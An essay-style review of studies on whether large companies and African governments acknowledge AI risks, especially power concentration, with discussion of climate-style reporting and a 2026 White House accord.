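In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied whether large companies publicly acknowledge AI risks. They examined 539 documents from the 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They counted a statement as an acknowledgement if the company recognised that a risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response. Language models helped classify the statements, and people checked every result.

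Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk, and almost no company in the sample acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics. Companies in the roles that experts consider most responsible for a risk were no more likely than other companies to mention it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent mentioned discrimination and 15 percent mentioned misaligned AI.

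The last finding counts against a simple version of the crowding-out argument. Laboratories test for signs of misalignment, so testability alone was not enough to get that risk into the documents. Familiarity and legal exposure may matter more, since companies have faced discrimination law for decades. Power centralization also differs from the other risks because a company may benefit from it. The risk section of an annual report lists what could hurt the business, and investors usually benefit when a company's market share grows.

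A company may manage a risk without announcing it, so not reporting a risk publicly doesn't prove neglect. The sample also leaves out companies that are not publicly listed, including several developers of the most capable models. But the finding shows that outsiders can't rely on voluntary reports to learn how companies handle their own power.

Saeri and colleagues hope that AI reporting will develop as climate reporting did. Companies first reported emissions inconsistently, then a task force gave them a common format in 2017, and later some reporting became compulsory. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent compared with similar European companies. Unlike emissions, though, power has no agreed unit of measurement.

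The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 shows how far the companies have gone towards a shared norm. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could make a takeover by a company's own leader harder, if the auditor can see how she uses the best models and the committee can overrule her. But neither report describes any limit on a company's market share or on how much of a government's work one supplier may do. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. An overseer the president chooses might restrain a company, but would be a weak check on a president who wanted to use its systems for himself.

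Other governments have even less influence over the companies that signed. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from a slightly larger group of countries. All the governments presented AI as a tool for development. Their safety concerns were mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and power concentration received little attention. Kenya is a partial exception, since its strategy lists the power of technology platforms as a problem. The sample is small and the ratings depend on the two researchers' judgment, so those for particular countries are less reliable than the general pattern.

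Iluobe and Selvan think limited money explains some of this, because a government that lacks hospitals and electricity will put them first. They also cite research suggesting that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities. If that is right, companies that hold concentrated power help keep power concentration off the agenda. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that no national parliament can govern structural risks alone. That is true of the race between the leading developers, but a country that buys its AI abroad can still use more than one supplier and keep its officials able to do the work themselves.
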